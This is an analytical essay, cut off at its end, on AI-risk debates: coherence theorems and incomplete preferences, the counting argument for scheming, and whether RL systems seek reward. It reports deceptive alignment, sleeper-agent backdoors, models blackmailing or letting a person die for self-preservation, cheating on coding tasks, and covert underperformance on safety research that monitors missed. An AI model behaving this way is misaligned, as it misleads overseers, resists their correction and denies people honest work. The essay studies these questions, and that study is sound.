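A commenter then found a mistake in the rule. Suppose an agent turns down $50 for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning $200. The ticket loses, and someone offers the agent $49. The rule forbids taking the money, because $49 is worse than the $50 the agent turned down. Thornley agreed this was a problem and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new about uncertain outcomes in the meantime.

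### A dispute about a definition

Much of the reaction concerned the title. Oliver Habryka called it "straightforwardly wrong", since the cited results are theorems and relate to coherence. He compared it to titling a post "There are no voting impossibility theorems". Arrow's theorem shows that no system for combining ranked votes can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Someone could reject one of the conditions, but it would be odd to conclude that the theorem doesn't exist and that everyone who mentioned it had made an error. Other readers found the title "click-baity" and preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, in which a coherence theorem shows that any agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour is consistent in some way.

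Thornley did not mind how people used the term "coherence theorem". He argued that the argument about AI needs one particular theorem, which does not exist, and that the weaker theorems that do exist do not support its conclusion. He also thought he had followed common usage, and Arbital's page on the subject supports him fairly well. It describes coherence theorems as showing, for example, that an agent must be following dominated strategies if its behaviour fits no consistent overall ranking. The title was still a poor choice, because it invited people to argue that weaker theorems exist, which Thornley had never denied.

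Habryka also thought Thornley was attacking a position that nobody held. A very powerful AI could violate the axioms in one tiny matter that never comes up, and Habryka was confident that the writers Thornley quoted knew this. Thornley replied that he was denying a much weaker claim they had made, that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility would follow a dominated strategy in at least *some* situation. An agent with gaps in its preferences and the right rule never does this, however unusual the offers it meets.

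Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem in a comment. Whenever an agent could not compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. If an agent's preferences were intransitive, he would lead it through a circle of trades. He wrote that this, together with the complete class theorem, produced at least one coherence theorem and refuted Thornley's post. The argument fails because an agent that follows Thornley's rule does object to the swap that completes the pump.

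Yudkowsky then compared the agent to a rock, which also can't be dominated because it has no preferences. He asked for a concrete example of something powerful that was neither coherent nor dominated. Thornley replied that we can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. His example was an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to A-minus and has a preferential gap between each of them and B. Yudkowsky wanted to see what such an agent would do. He also pointed out that agents are dominated when they pass up free money, not only when somebody takes money from them.

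Thornley's argument about transitivity was weaker. A reader described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. It might choose C over A, pay a cent to trade up to B, then pay another cent to trade up to A. Thornley answered that an agent that foresaw these offers would choose A at once. But he had become less convinced that advanced AI would know its offers in advance, and without that assumption the agent did seem liable to lose money this way. He allowed that AI might therefore have transitive preferences, and asked readers to judge the post by what it showed about completeness.

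### Would the gaps last?

Habryka asked for a realistic case in which a powerful and useful system has incomplete preferences. Another reader offered three. Comparing every pair of options might take too much computation. A system might learn its values from people, whose own preferences are incomplete. Or its developers might train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, so that it takes the default whatever trade it is offered.

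Thornley also wanted to use incomplete preferences to design an AI that would neither resist being switched off nor try to bring it about. An AI with complete preferences will often prefer one state of the off switch to the other, which gives it a reason to interfere. Thornley proposed giving the AI gaps in its preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times, which would work only if those gaps lasted.

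Charlie Steiner, one of the commenters, doubted that gaps in an agent's preferences would stay visible in its behaviour. If the agent sticks to its past choices, then after enough of them it will look from the outside as if its preferences were complete. Thornley thought this was a good point and was still working out his answer. Another critic, Lucius, went further and argued that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so only their behaviour matters. Thornley replied, much as Shah had argued in 2018, that behaviour alone doesn't reveal even a money pump, since the agent might value the sequence of trades. The coherence argument therefore needs an assumption about what the agent cares about, and with that assumption an observer can also detect gaps.

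In June 2023, John Wentworth and David Lorell made a more serious version of the objection in a post called *Why Not Subagents?*. An earlier post by Wentworth had described an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that makes a trade only when every member gains. Such a committee can miss out by refusing to swap A for B when the next offer would replace B with something better than A. Wentworth and Lorell argued that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, and that the members would do better by striking deals with each other, which would make the committee's preferences more complete.

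A coin toss shows how this can happen. On heads, the agent may have the egg or the album. On tails, it may have the album or the egg with a dollar. Because its preferences have gaps, it might take the egg on heads and the album on tails. But it would do better to take the album on heads and the egg with a dollar on tails, since that gives it the same even chance of the album and adds a dollar to the egg. If the agent plans before the toss, it should therefore rule out the first plan. Each remaining plan fits an ordinary ranking, with the album above both egg options, below both, or between them.

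Sami Petersen answered in August 2023 with *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, after Thornley and Wentworth had commented on drafts. His demanding standard requires that an agent never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. His rule tells the agent to consider whole plans, discard any that are worse than another available plan, and choose freely among the rest, as long as it never picks one that was worse than an earlier alternative. He proved that an agent following this rule meets the standard, even when outcomes are uncertain, and never has to choose against its preferences. This result is stronger than Thornley's informal proof and answers the charge that gaps must lead to dominated strategies.

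He then argued that the rule doesn't gradually remove the gaps when the agent can foresee the choices it might face. His example was a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off for the water. Unforeseen choices can remove some gaps. For example, an agent that turned down the egg with a dollar must take the album if it unexpectedly has to choose between the album and the plain egg. But Petersen showed that unforeseen choices can't always remove every gap. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare options within a group but never across groups, no number of unforeseen choices will force it to rank the best option in one group against the best in another.

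Wentworth took a couple of months to work through the post and then objected that Petersen had proved the wrong thing. In his view, the rule only moved the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan arbitrarily. From then on, the agent acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If the plan involves keeping its operators from pressing the off switch, the agent will resist them, which is the behaviour Thornley wanted to prevent.

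Petersen replied that the agent's choice doesn't reveal a preference, since it might choose differently if it faced the same options again. He also explained that the rule was only one part of Thornley's design, and other conditions were meant to stop the agent from touching the switch. Over several long comments they narrowed the disagreement to whether a capable agent that follows the rule would still show gaps in its behaviour. Petersen thought his results gave grounds for optimism, but he had not yet worked out how an agent that met all of Thornley's conditions would behave. So an agent with gaps can avoid losing out, but it is less clear whether the gaps would survive in the form Thornley's design needs.

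### The theorem of 2024

Wentworth next published *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), which covers agents that care only about the final state of the world. It improves on the older arguments in that it involves no traders or money pumps. As Wentworth acknowledged, the proof fails if the agent is unsure what state the world is in, and it concerns only the preferences an agent reveals through its choices.

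The theorem treats every gap as indifference, including the one between the egg and the album. Suppose a robot always has a choice between two of three endings: the egg, the egg with a dollar, or the album. When the album is one of the two, the robot sometimes picks it and sometimes picks the other option. When the choice is between the egg and the egg with a dollar, it always takes the dollar. If a single set of values makes all these choices optimal, the egg must be worth as much as the album, and the album as much as the egg with a dollar. All three endings then have the same value, so the values don't reflect the robot's preference for getting the dollar.

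So only a completely flat scale of values fits this robot. But it has never passed up a dollar it could have had, and the theorem doesn't show that the robot follows a dominated strategy in Thornley's sense. To show that the robot loses something, one has to consider several situations together and weigh their probabilities, as in the coin toss, and this theorem has no probabilities.

A reader who replied to *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* made the related complaint that the mathematics looked right but seemed to assume from the start that outcomes have utilities which the agent tries to maximise. The reader also accused people of a "motte-and-bailey", which means defending a modest claim when challenged but otherwise relying on a much bolder one. Here, people would defend the claim that one can describe an AI as a utility maximiser, but otherwise rely on the claim that it will be a frightening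 kind of maximiser.

### Who noticed first?

The error lasted on the forums from 2007 to 2023, but decision theorists had known about the underlying problem for much longer. Robert Aumann, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes him as part of a long tradition of doubt. In 2006, Robert Nau showed in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that without completeness, an agent's preferences correspond to a set of expected utilities instead of a single one.

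The literature on incomplete preferences had reached the forums before Thornley's post, and Wentworth had already written about the subject. When someone under Thornley's post linked to two old comments about realistic cases of incompleteness, Habryka called them great and found that he had strongly upvoted both at the time. Some readers had therefore seen the objection and liked it, yet people kept citing the theorems. Thornley quoted the mistaken posts one by one, while the old comments had not named them.

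A journal paper on the same argument appeared at almost the same time. When Thornley asked the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales for comments on his draft, Bales sent back a draft of his own. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), Bales rejects the argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility because it will avoid exploitation. His view of money pumps differs somewhat from Thornley's, and he thinks the way the argument fails teaches us something about how to model advanced AI.

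*Philosophical Studies* published the paper in a special issue on AI safety. A philosophy database listed it on 23 August 2023, six months after Thornley's post. One of the issue's editors announced it on LessWrong in *[Linkpost] Will AI avoid exploitation?* and said the site had often discussed its subject. The forum therefore published first, but two philosophers had reached the problem independently and were reading each other's drafts. It took people trained in the relevant discipline to press the point, and a referee with the same training could have done so in 2007.

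### What people changed

Yudkowsky replied most directly of the writers Thornley quoted, and conceded nothing. Habryka, who had not written any of the main texts, came to think that arguing against completeness was worthwhile. He found Thornley's arguments "not amazing" but a decent contribution, and wished Thornley had left out the accusation that everyone who cited the theorems was mistaken. Thornley revised his own position the most, changing his rule and retreating on transitivity in the comments. He also agreed with a reader that developers who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser. But he denied that theorems or money pumps would push an agent with gaps in its preferences to become one later.

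Academic papers took up the correction fairly quickly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes coherence arguments as weaker than alignment researchers had often assumed. It draws on Petersen's work to argue that agents with incomplete preferences can escape money pumps, and on Bales's to argue that maximising expected utility can have serious drawbacks and limited benefits. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) still uses the term "coherence theorems", but adds a caveat missing from the earlier posts, that the theorems assume axioms about preferences and that real preferences can be incomplete. By December 2025, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* was arguing that designers of safe AI should abandon completeness when an AI has to balance competing aims.

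The wider argument continued on the forums. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a post from May 2026, still argued that a utility function need not be about resources. This point is closer to Shah's objection than to Thornley's.

Researchers have begun to test AI systems for the properties that the theorems assume. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Mazeika and colleagues that larger language models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility. This is some evidence that training makes systems more coherent, whatever the theorems prove. But an experiment that makes a model pick one of two options can't by itself distinguish a gap from indifference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* makes the same complaint about the human judgements that developers use to train AI, since people usually have to name a favourite and can't say that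 the options are incomparable. To find a gap, an experimenter would have to add the dollar to the egg and see whether the answer changes.

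## The counting argument for scheming and the 2024 attack on it

If an advanced AI does pursue goals consistently, it matters which goals training has given it. Several writers have argued that those goals will probably be bad, because there are far more bad goals than good ones, and most bad goals would give the AI a reason to behave well until training is over. This is the counting argument for scheming. In February 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked it in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, and commenters disputed at length what the argument's proponents had been counting.

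### From possible goals to likely goals

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it does, until it scores well on a set of examples. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), makes many small adjustments that tend to improve the score. Developers can see how the network behaves on the examples, but they don't write its goals, if it has any.

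In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training might produce a network that searches for plans that serve an objective of its own, which might differ from the one its developers had in mind. If the network also understood how training works, it could do what the developers wanted so that they would not change its objective. The paper called such a network deceptively aligned.

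In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compared well-behaved AI systems to three Christians who obey God. Christ wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible requires. Blaise Pascal has desires of his own and obeys because he expects obedience to help him satisfy them. Hubinger counted essentially one Christ, since only one set of values matches God's exactly. He counted several Luthers, since people can identify and read the Bible in different ways, and many more Pascals, since almost any long-term desire gives a person a reason to obey.

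He acknowledged the analysis's main weakness, that researchers understand the inductive biases of machine learning poorly. An inductive bias is a tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that fit the examples equally well. He therefore worked through two scenarios, one in which the result depends heavily on the path training takes and one in which it doesn't. A forum summary, *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, describes the claims as "somewhat speculative".

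Joe Carlsmith examined the argument at much greater length in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He defined a schemer as an AI that does well in training in order to achieve a goal that extends beyond the training episode, the stretch of activity for which it gets a score. An AI that lies only because its trainers accidentally rewarded lying is not a schemer. Carlsmith also assumed that the AI has goals and understands its own situation, and that developers trained it on varied, long tasks.

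In his strict version of the counting argument, an AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because each gives it a reason to score well for now. So there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith explained this version without endorsing it, because it ignores which goals training favours. He preferred a hazy version, in which there seem to be lots of ways for an AI to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids them. He called this argument "not especially principled", but he thought some version of it lay behind most other arguments for scheming. Given his assumptions, he put the probability of scheming at about 25%.

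Suppose, for example, that 100 goals would all lead to a high score, and that one is benign while the other 99 would make the AI a schemer. If training is equally likely to produce each goal, the chance of a schemer is 99%. If training is instead 1,000 times as likely to produce the benign goal as each of the others, the chance of a schemer is 99/(1,000 + 99), or about 9%.

The number of goals is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the count alone which answer is right. The strict argument works only if the weights are at least roughly equal. The hazy argument requires only that we don't know the weights, and so can't be confident that they favour the benign goal enough to make scheming negligible.

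### Why don't networks always overfit?

Belrose and Pope began with an argument of the same form whose conclusion is false. A network overfits when it learns its training examples but not the pattern behind them, so it fails on new ones. A network has to behave in a fairly specific way to do well on new examples, but it can do almost anything on them if it overfits. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by this argument we should expect SGD to produce a network that overfits.

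The 2024 attack on the counting argument used the example of a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums. Researchers trained the network on 992 problems, which left 99,999,008 pairs for which it could give any of the 19,999 answers and still have a perfect training score. Almost all of the functions that fit the training problems are useless, since one picked at random would get only about one in 20,000 of the unseen problems right. Yet real networks trained on this task do learn to add.

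Belrose and Pope used an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the useless functions. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for doing badly on data outside the training set, and got networks with almost perfect training scores that did little better than chance on new data. Ordinary training with SGD found a network that scored 98.5% on new data, even though many of the bad networks had weights close to its own.

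This is strong evidence against treating training as a random draw from all the functions that fit the examples, and it defeats the strict argument as Carlsmith stated it. Belrose and Pope thought the hazy argument failed too. Before deep learning, someone could have argued in the same way that overfitting deserves substantial weight because there are lots of ways to overfit. Many researchers did find this reasoning plausible, and a well-known 2006 textbook illustrated it with curves that pass through every data point but fit badly between them.

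### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope blamed both failures on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some of them. The rule works for dice only because people make them to land on each face equally often. If we spread our probability evenly over all the angles at which a die could in principle come to rest, we would expect dice to balance on their corners, which almost never happens.

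The principle also gives different answers for the same AI depending on how we divide up the possibilities. In the example with 100 goals, it gives a 99% chance of a schemer if we count each goal separately. If we count only two possibilities, scheming and not scheming, the chance is 50%. If we then divide the non-schemers into those that want what we want and those that want a high score, the chance falls to a third.

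A LessWrong post of May 2026 made the same point with Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and we draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we draw it. If we pick its two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If we pick the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle, the probability is 1/4. In the same way, "a random goal" means little until someone says how training selects goals.

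### Does an AI have a goal apart from its behaviour?

The philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to save the principle of indifference by applying it only to a thing's most basic causes. If an AI's goals cause its behaviour, this would help the counting argument for scheming, because we could spread our probability evenly over goals without doing so over behaviours. The argument for scheming would then survive even though the one for overfitting would fail.

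Belrose and Pope replied that goals probably aren't basic in this way. Carlsmith's report had noted that some discussions of scheming imagine an AI with a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. Belrose and Pope instead expected training to produce a collection of habits that different situations trigger. People may or may not find it useful to summarise these habits as a goal. A fully separate engine would have to keep information that might be useful for any possible goal, which is inefficient, and networks usually do better when training shapes the whole network for one task.

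Even a system with an explicit internal objective might not be very dangerous. They imagined a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a second program picks the one that looks least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, the system might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. That would be a bad result, but far less extreme than blackmailing the hospital's managers to prevent all future surgery. The second program learned from old records what safe and risky plans looked like, so strange plots wouldn't get the best scores.

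This part of the critique was less convincing. John Wentworth, who had defended coherence arguments against Shah, pointed out that evolution shapes whole organisms and still produces bodies with distinct parts. To show that goals can explain behaviour, Carlsmith gave the example of buying a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York. Belrose and Pope had written that evolution and SGD only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. One commenter answered that this means situations in the training data, which may differ from later ones. Another mentioned that birth rates in China and South Korea are around one child per woman or lower, which is odd for creatures that evolution shaped to reproduce.

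A co-author later explained that the section was a fallback that mattered only to readers who still accepted some form of the principle of indifference. It wasn't meant to deny that it will be useful to describe some AI systems as having goals.

They ended by putting the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of an argument for scheming doesn't make scheming unlikely, so they also needed evidence that training works against it. They offered some briefly and left the details to a future post. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on some subtle sign that it could now escape. This is weak support for such a low number, and a commenter who agreed with them about both versions of the counting argument still thought it far too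 early for such confidence.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith welcomed the critique and said that if the arguments for scheming were all bogus, that would be very good news and would change his overall view of the risk. But he didn't think Belrose and Pope had refuted the hazy argument.

Carlsmith asked readers to imagine that Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it would be odd to feel sure that he didn't eat Chinese food. We might then learn that he went golfing last week, even though the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure, but this tells us little about his dinner. Similarly, Carlsmith thought it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had tested for it, and that the absence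 of overfitting didn't show that SGD avoids schemers.

The reply successfully answers the claim that counting is never useful. Belrose and Pope had not worked out how we should reason in Bob's case, or about a murder in a town of 1,000 people when we have no particular suspect. Belrose said she hoped to write an essay on the principle.

The comparison with golf is weaker. Which goal an AI learns is a question about how it generalises from training, so the success of networks on new examples is more relevant to it than Bob's hobbies are to his taste in food. Carlsmith accepted that this success could count as evidence if someone identified the property that SGD favours and showed that schemers lack it. He thought the obvious candidate was simplicity, but some people argue that schemers can have simpler goals than honest systems. He also said that direct evidence about SGD's biases would matter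 much more than the merits of counting, and that he would happily pay less attention to counting if someone produced such evidence.

He also complained that the post, presented as a survey of the main arguments for scheming, left out two from his report. Both concern the path that training takes. In one, an AI first picks up a goal that happens to go along with good performance, then starts scheming to protect that goal once it understands how training works. This argument doesn't directly rely on equal weights.

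### Counting functions, weights or programs

In March 2024, the AI researcher Alex Turner published a companion memo to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He had read a draft and thought it was better than the final version because it explained more clearly where the counting argument goes wrong. In his view, the mistake was to count functions when stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts weights.

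Many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. To adapt the earlier example, suppose 100 functions fit the training data and only one of them generalises, but 1,000 settings of the weights produce that one while a single setting produces each of the others. If we pick one of these 1,099 settings at random, we have about a 91% chance of getting the function that generalises. Turner therefore thought a sound counting argument would have to estimate how much of the space of weights leads to scheming. That is much harder, and he doubted anyone could do it yet.

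Belrose disagreed with him about what the mistake was. She thought that it was wrong to assume equal probabilities over anything, and that a calculation based on how developers set the starting weights would not be a counting argument.

Turner limited his conclusion to systems that developers train on large amounts of text and then adjust lightly with human feedback. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. Companies now train AI agents to carry out long tasks, so the memo applies to less of current practice than it did in 2024.

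Hubinger replied that he had never meant to count functions and that doing so is never sound. He preferred to count programs, giving more weight to those that need fewer instructions. The weighting works like writing a program in 0s and 1s by tossing a coin for each digit. If the program has to start with 10 particular digits to draw a straight line, the chance of getting it is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If it needs 20 particular digits to memorise a list of points, the chance is about 1 in a million. The memorising program's freedom to do anything on new points doesn't raise that chance, because all those variations share it. Counted this way, programs mostly generalise, so the overfitting argument fails for a reason that needn't affect the argument about scheming.

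He then applied the method to goals. Suppose the benign goal takes 20 digits to specify and each scheming goal takes 25, of which 10 give the AI some long-term goal and 15 settle which one. Each scheming goal is then 32 times less likely than the benign one, but there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, of them, so together they are 1,024 times more likely. Hubinger also took the absence of overfitting as a reason for worry. It suggests that networks favour simple solutions that account for a lot of data, and he thought deception might be one.

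The mathematics is consistent, but the result depends entirely on the assumed lengths. If giving an AI a long-term goal took 22 digits, the benign goal would be four times as likely as all the scheming goals together. Nobody has measured these lengths in a real network. Hubinger said that people could contest his assumption, and that he had chosen the simplest model to show that a counting argument need not predict overfitting.

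Belrose objected that SGD adjusts the weights of a fixed-size network rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger answered that he could use a more realistic model, and that he would gladly count weight settings if researchers understood them well enough, which they don't. Another commenter pointed out that Hubinger had allowed for only one non-deceptive goal. A network might instead learn one of many goals that closely track its score. These would be imperfect but not deceptive, and might be safe enough in practice. Hubinger agreed, replying, "Yep, that's exactly right."

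### Overfitting shows up in tests

One reader objected that people learned to train networks well only after many failures. Overfitting is rare now because researchers worked hard to get rid of it, so its rarity doesn't show that they were wrong to expect it. Nobody yet has a proven method for preventing scheming, and researchers may not be able to risk many failed attempts.

The objection is right about the history, but the strict argument still fails. If training really were a random draw from all the functions that fit 992 addition problems, no ordinary improvement in technique could overcome such odds. But the objection does identify a real difference between overfitting and scheming. Developers can detect overfitting by testing the network on held-out examples, whereas a competent schemer would deliberately do well on those too.

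Reviewers returned to this difference in LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2024. One defended the critique with a video game experiment published by Langosco and colleagues in 2022. The researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right rather than to get the coin. When they moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin. Any number of bizarre rules would also have fitted the new examples, but the AI didn't learn one of those.

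Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that better examples help less once an AI can scheme. Any goal then fits all the training data, because the AI can best achieve it by giving the right answers for now. The AI in the video game couldn't reason like this, and Byrnes wasn't sure this was a good way to think about the best language models at the time. He agreed that if other considerations rule out this kind of scheming, counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom. His reply led the reviewer to lower a provisional vote for the post from +9 to +1.

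### The argument in 2025 and 2026

The counting argument also survived in the popular case for AI risk. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also quoted them as arguing that most possible goals that would make an AI act friendly don't produce good results when the AI pursues them hard. They answered that, by the same logic, most possible motives for bringing home-made cookies to the office may not be generous, but nobody concludes that a colleague's cookies are poisoned.

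The cookie example shows that counting the possible motives isn't enough to judge which one is likely. But we know a lot about colleagues, including that they very rarely poison people, and much less about the motives of a new type of AI.

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compared the case for doom with a creationist argument that useful proteins are such a tiny fraction of all possible proteins that evolution could never find one. Evolution modifies proteins that already work. The human proteins that detect red and green light are about 96% similar, so evolution can get from one to the other fairly easily. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and from data that people produced. Gyges traced the error to a 2008 essay that stressed how many minds are possible. He concluded that careless developers might build something disastrous, but that this is not inevitable.

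This is a good reply to anyone who treats a new AI as a random draw from all possible minds, but it is less fair to suggest that Yudkowsky and Soares have no other argument. Barnett and colleagues say the book relies heavily on an analogy with evolution, which shaped people to survive and reproduce and gave them a taste for ice cream. That analogy may be poor, but it is a claim about how selection works.

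The May 2026 post on Bertrand's paradox took a more moderate position than Belrose and Pope, which was that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how companies actually train AI. A commenter on the post argued that, of all the possible weight settings of a gigantic network that would produce a superintelligence, only a vanishing fraction would produce a friendly one. The author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. The commenter agreed that most of the work is in finding out how training shifts the odds.

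### What experiments on covert misbehaviour show

By the time of the critique, Hubinger had turned from theory to experiments. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), he and his colleagues trained language models to misbehave when they saw a trigger, then gave them ordinary safety training. The hidden behaviour survived in large models but not in small ones. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, he said this disproved the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning. A critic objected that the researchers had trained the deception in themselves, and that deception which arose as a means to some other goal might be easier to remove. Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was perhaps too strong, but still thought the result was the best evidence available.

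Yudkowsky and Soares listed cases of models behaving badly in ways no one had planted. In tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and in an invented scenario, models from several companies let a person die to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues replied that such behaviour is rare and very human, so it doesn't support the idea that AI systems have alien goals.

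In a more worrying case, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that staff had seen its GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during ordinary research work. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, without saying that it was holding back. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed essentially the same on both versions.

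These results make it hard to defend 0.1% as an estimate for covert misbehaviour in general. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. The monitors mostly missed the misbehaviour, which also weakens the argument that such behaviour must be rare because people rarely catch it.

But this isn't yet scheming in Carlsmith's sense. To show scheming, researchers would need evidence that the model behaved well in training *in order to* pursue some later goal. Astra's poor work was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved things like teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI said that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Other experiments in 2026 found that training can teach models to please whoever grades them, which is a third motive.

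The results are also very weak evidence about whether the counting argument was valid. Suppose someone predicts that a train will be late because there are more ways to be late than to be on time. If the train is late, the prediction was right, but the reasoning was still bad, because it would have led to the same prediction for a railway that always runs on time. Likewise, the counting argument would have led to the same prediction for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-6 Astra. To test it, researchers would have to find out how often training produces each type of goal, and how this changes with the data and the training method. An AI that quietly resists work it finds unethical also looks more like one that learned from human writing than one whose goals were picked at random from a vast list.

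### What the dispute settled

People on the forums found the flaw in the strict argument. Carlsmith had already warned about it in his report, but Belrose and Pope made it vivid, and their comparison with overfitting gave readers a simple way to check similar arguments. They published about three months after the report and a year and a half after Hubinger's talk, though Gyges dates the underlying idea to 2008.

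The people they criticised answered quickly and at length. None of them withdrew an argument, and Carlsmith could fairly say that he had never endorsed the strict version. Hubinger's defence is harder to assess, because his talk hadn't made clear what he was counting. When someone in the audience asked what he meant by the space of models, he said that he sometimes meant the weights and sometimes the functions, and that the two were pretty close. His 2024 reply relied mainly on the difference between them. He admitted it was fair to ask why he hadn't written up a more careful version, but said he was busy with experiments and hoped someone else would do it.

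The critics also conceded little. Several readers complained that "no evidence" in the post's title was too strong, since the post had shown, at most, that the evidence was weak. One of the authors replied that it was fine to call a negligible amount of evidence "no evidence". Wentworth thought the post had basically refuted a common but mediocre version of the argument, and that a better version existed.

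Private review of the draft didn't prevent the misunderstanding. Before publication, one commenter had told Turner and Pope that Hubinger didn't mean to count functions, and had shared the comments with Belrose, who said she never saw them. Belrose also thought that counting functions was the most natural reading, and that the alternatives were weaker still. A journal editor could have made the authors answer the commenter's objection in the text, and made Hubinger define his terms before publishing his argument. On LessWrong, readers had to piece the answers together from the comments.

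Specialists, at least, now rely less on the strict argument. Even defenders of counting usually say that some possibilities must get more weight than others, and the dispute is now about what the weights are. The bolder version still appears in arguments for the general public. In the May 2026 discussion, the same commenter who agreed that training largely determines the result put the odds that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in a number with thousands of digits, and added that he had made the figure up.

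## Do trained systems pursue reward? A correction that later evidence tested

The dispute over counting left open which goals training favours. One old answer was that a system trained by reinforcement learning will come to pursue reward. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for how well they turned out. An algorithm then adjusts the system to make highly rewarded actions more likely.

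A system that wanted reward might realise that it could get more by taking control of whatever sends the reward. Researchers call this wireheading. The system would then have a reason to stop people from taking back control. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, who later wrote the memo on counting functions, argued that many people simply assumed that systems trained with reinforcement learning (RL) would want reward. He had believed this himself, despite writing his doctorate on RL theory. He blamed textbooks, which describe an agent's job as maximising reward, and the word "reward" itself, which suggests something the system would enjoy.

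### What reward does to a network

In Turner's account, reward changes the network's parameters. Whether the network comes to represent reward and seek it is a further question.

His example was a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin while a person rewards it by pressing a button. When the person presses the button, the robot is probably processing information about rubbish, so training strengthens its tendency to spot rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later find out what the button does and could then press it itself, but training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses.

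Turner defined a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. For example, a cleaning robot of this kind would rather press its reward button and leave the room dirty than clean the room with the button disconnected.

Training selects systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argued that such systems need not pursue it. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people don't generally aim to have as many descendants as possible. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that goes along with it. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. Turner added that a robot which already cares about tidiness has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it could turn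 the robot into one that cares about buttons.

These arguments show that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of RL. But Turner also forecast that reward would be at most a secondary and fairly weak motive in intelligent systems, and he wrote that wireheading had never been a likely problem unless someone could explain in detail how training would produce it. That forecast depended on how networks learn, and in 2022 there was little evidence about this for advanced systems.

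### Objections from other researchers

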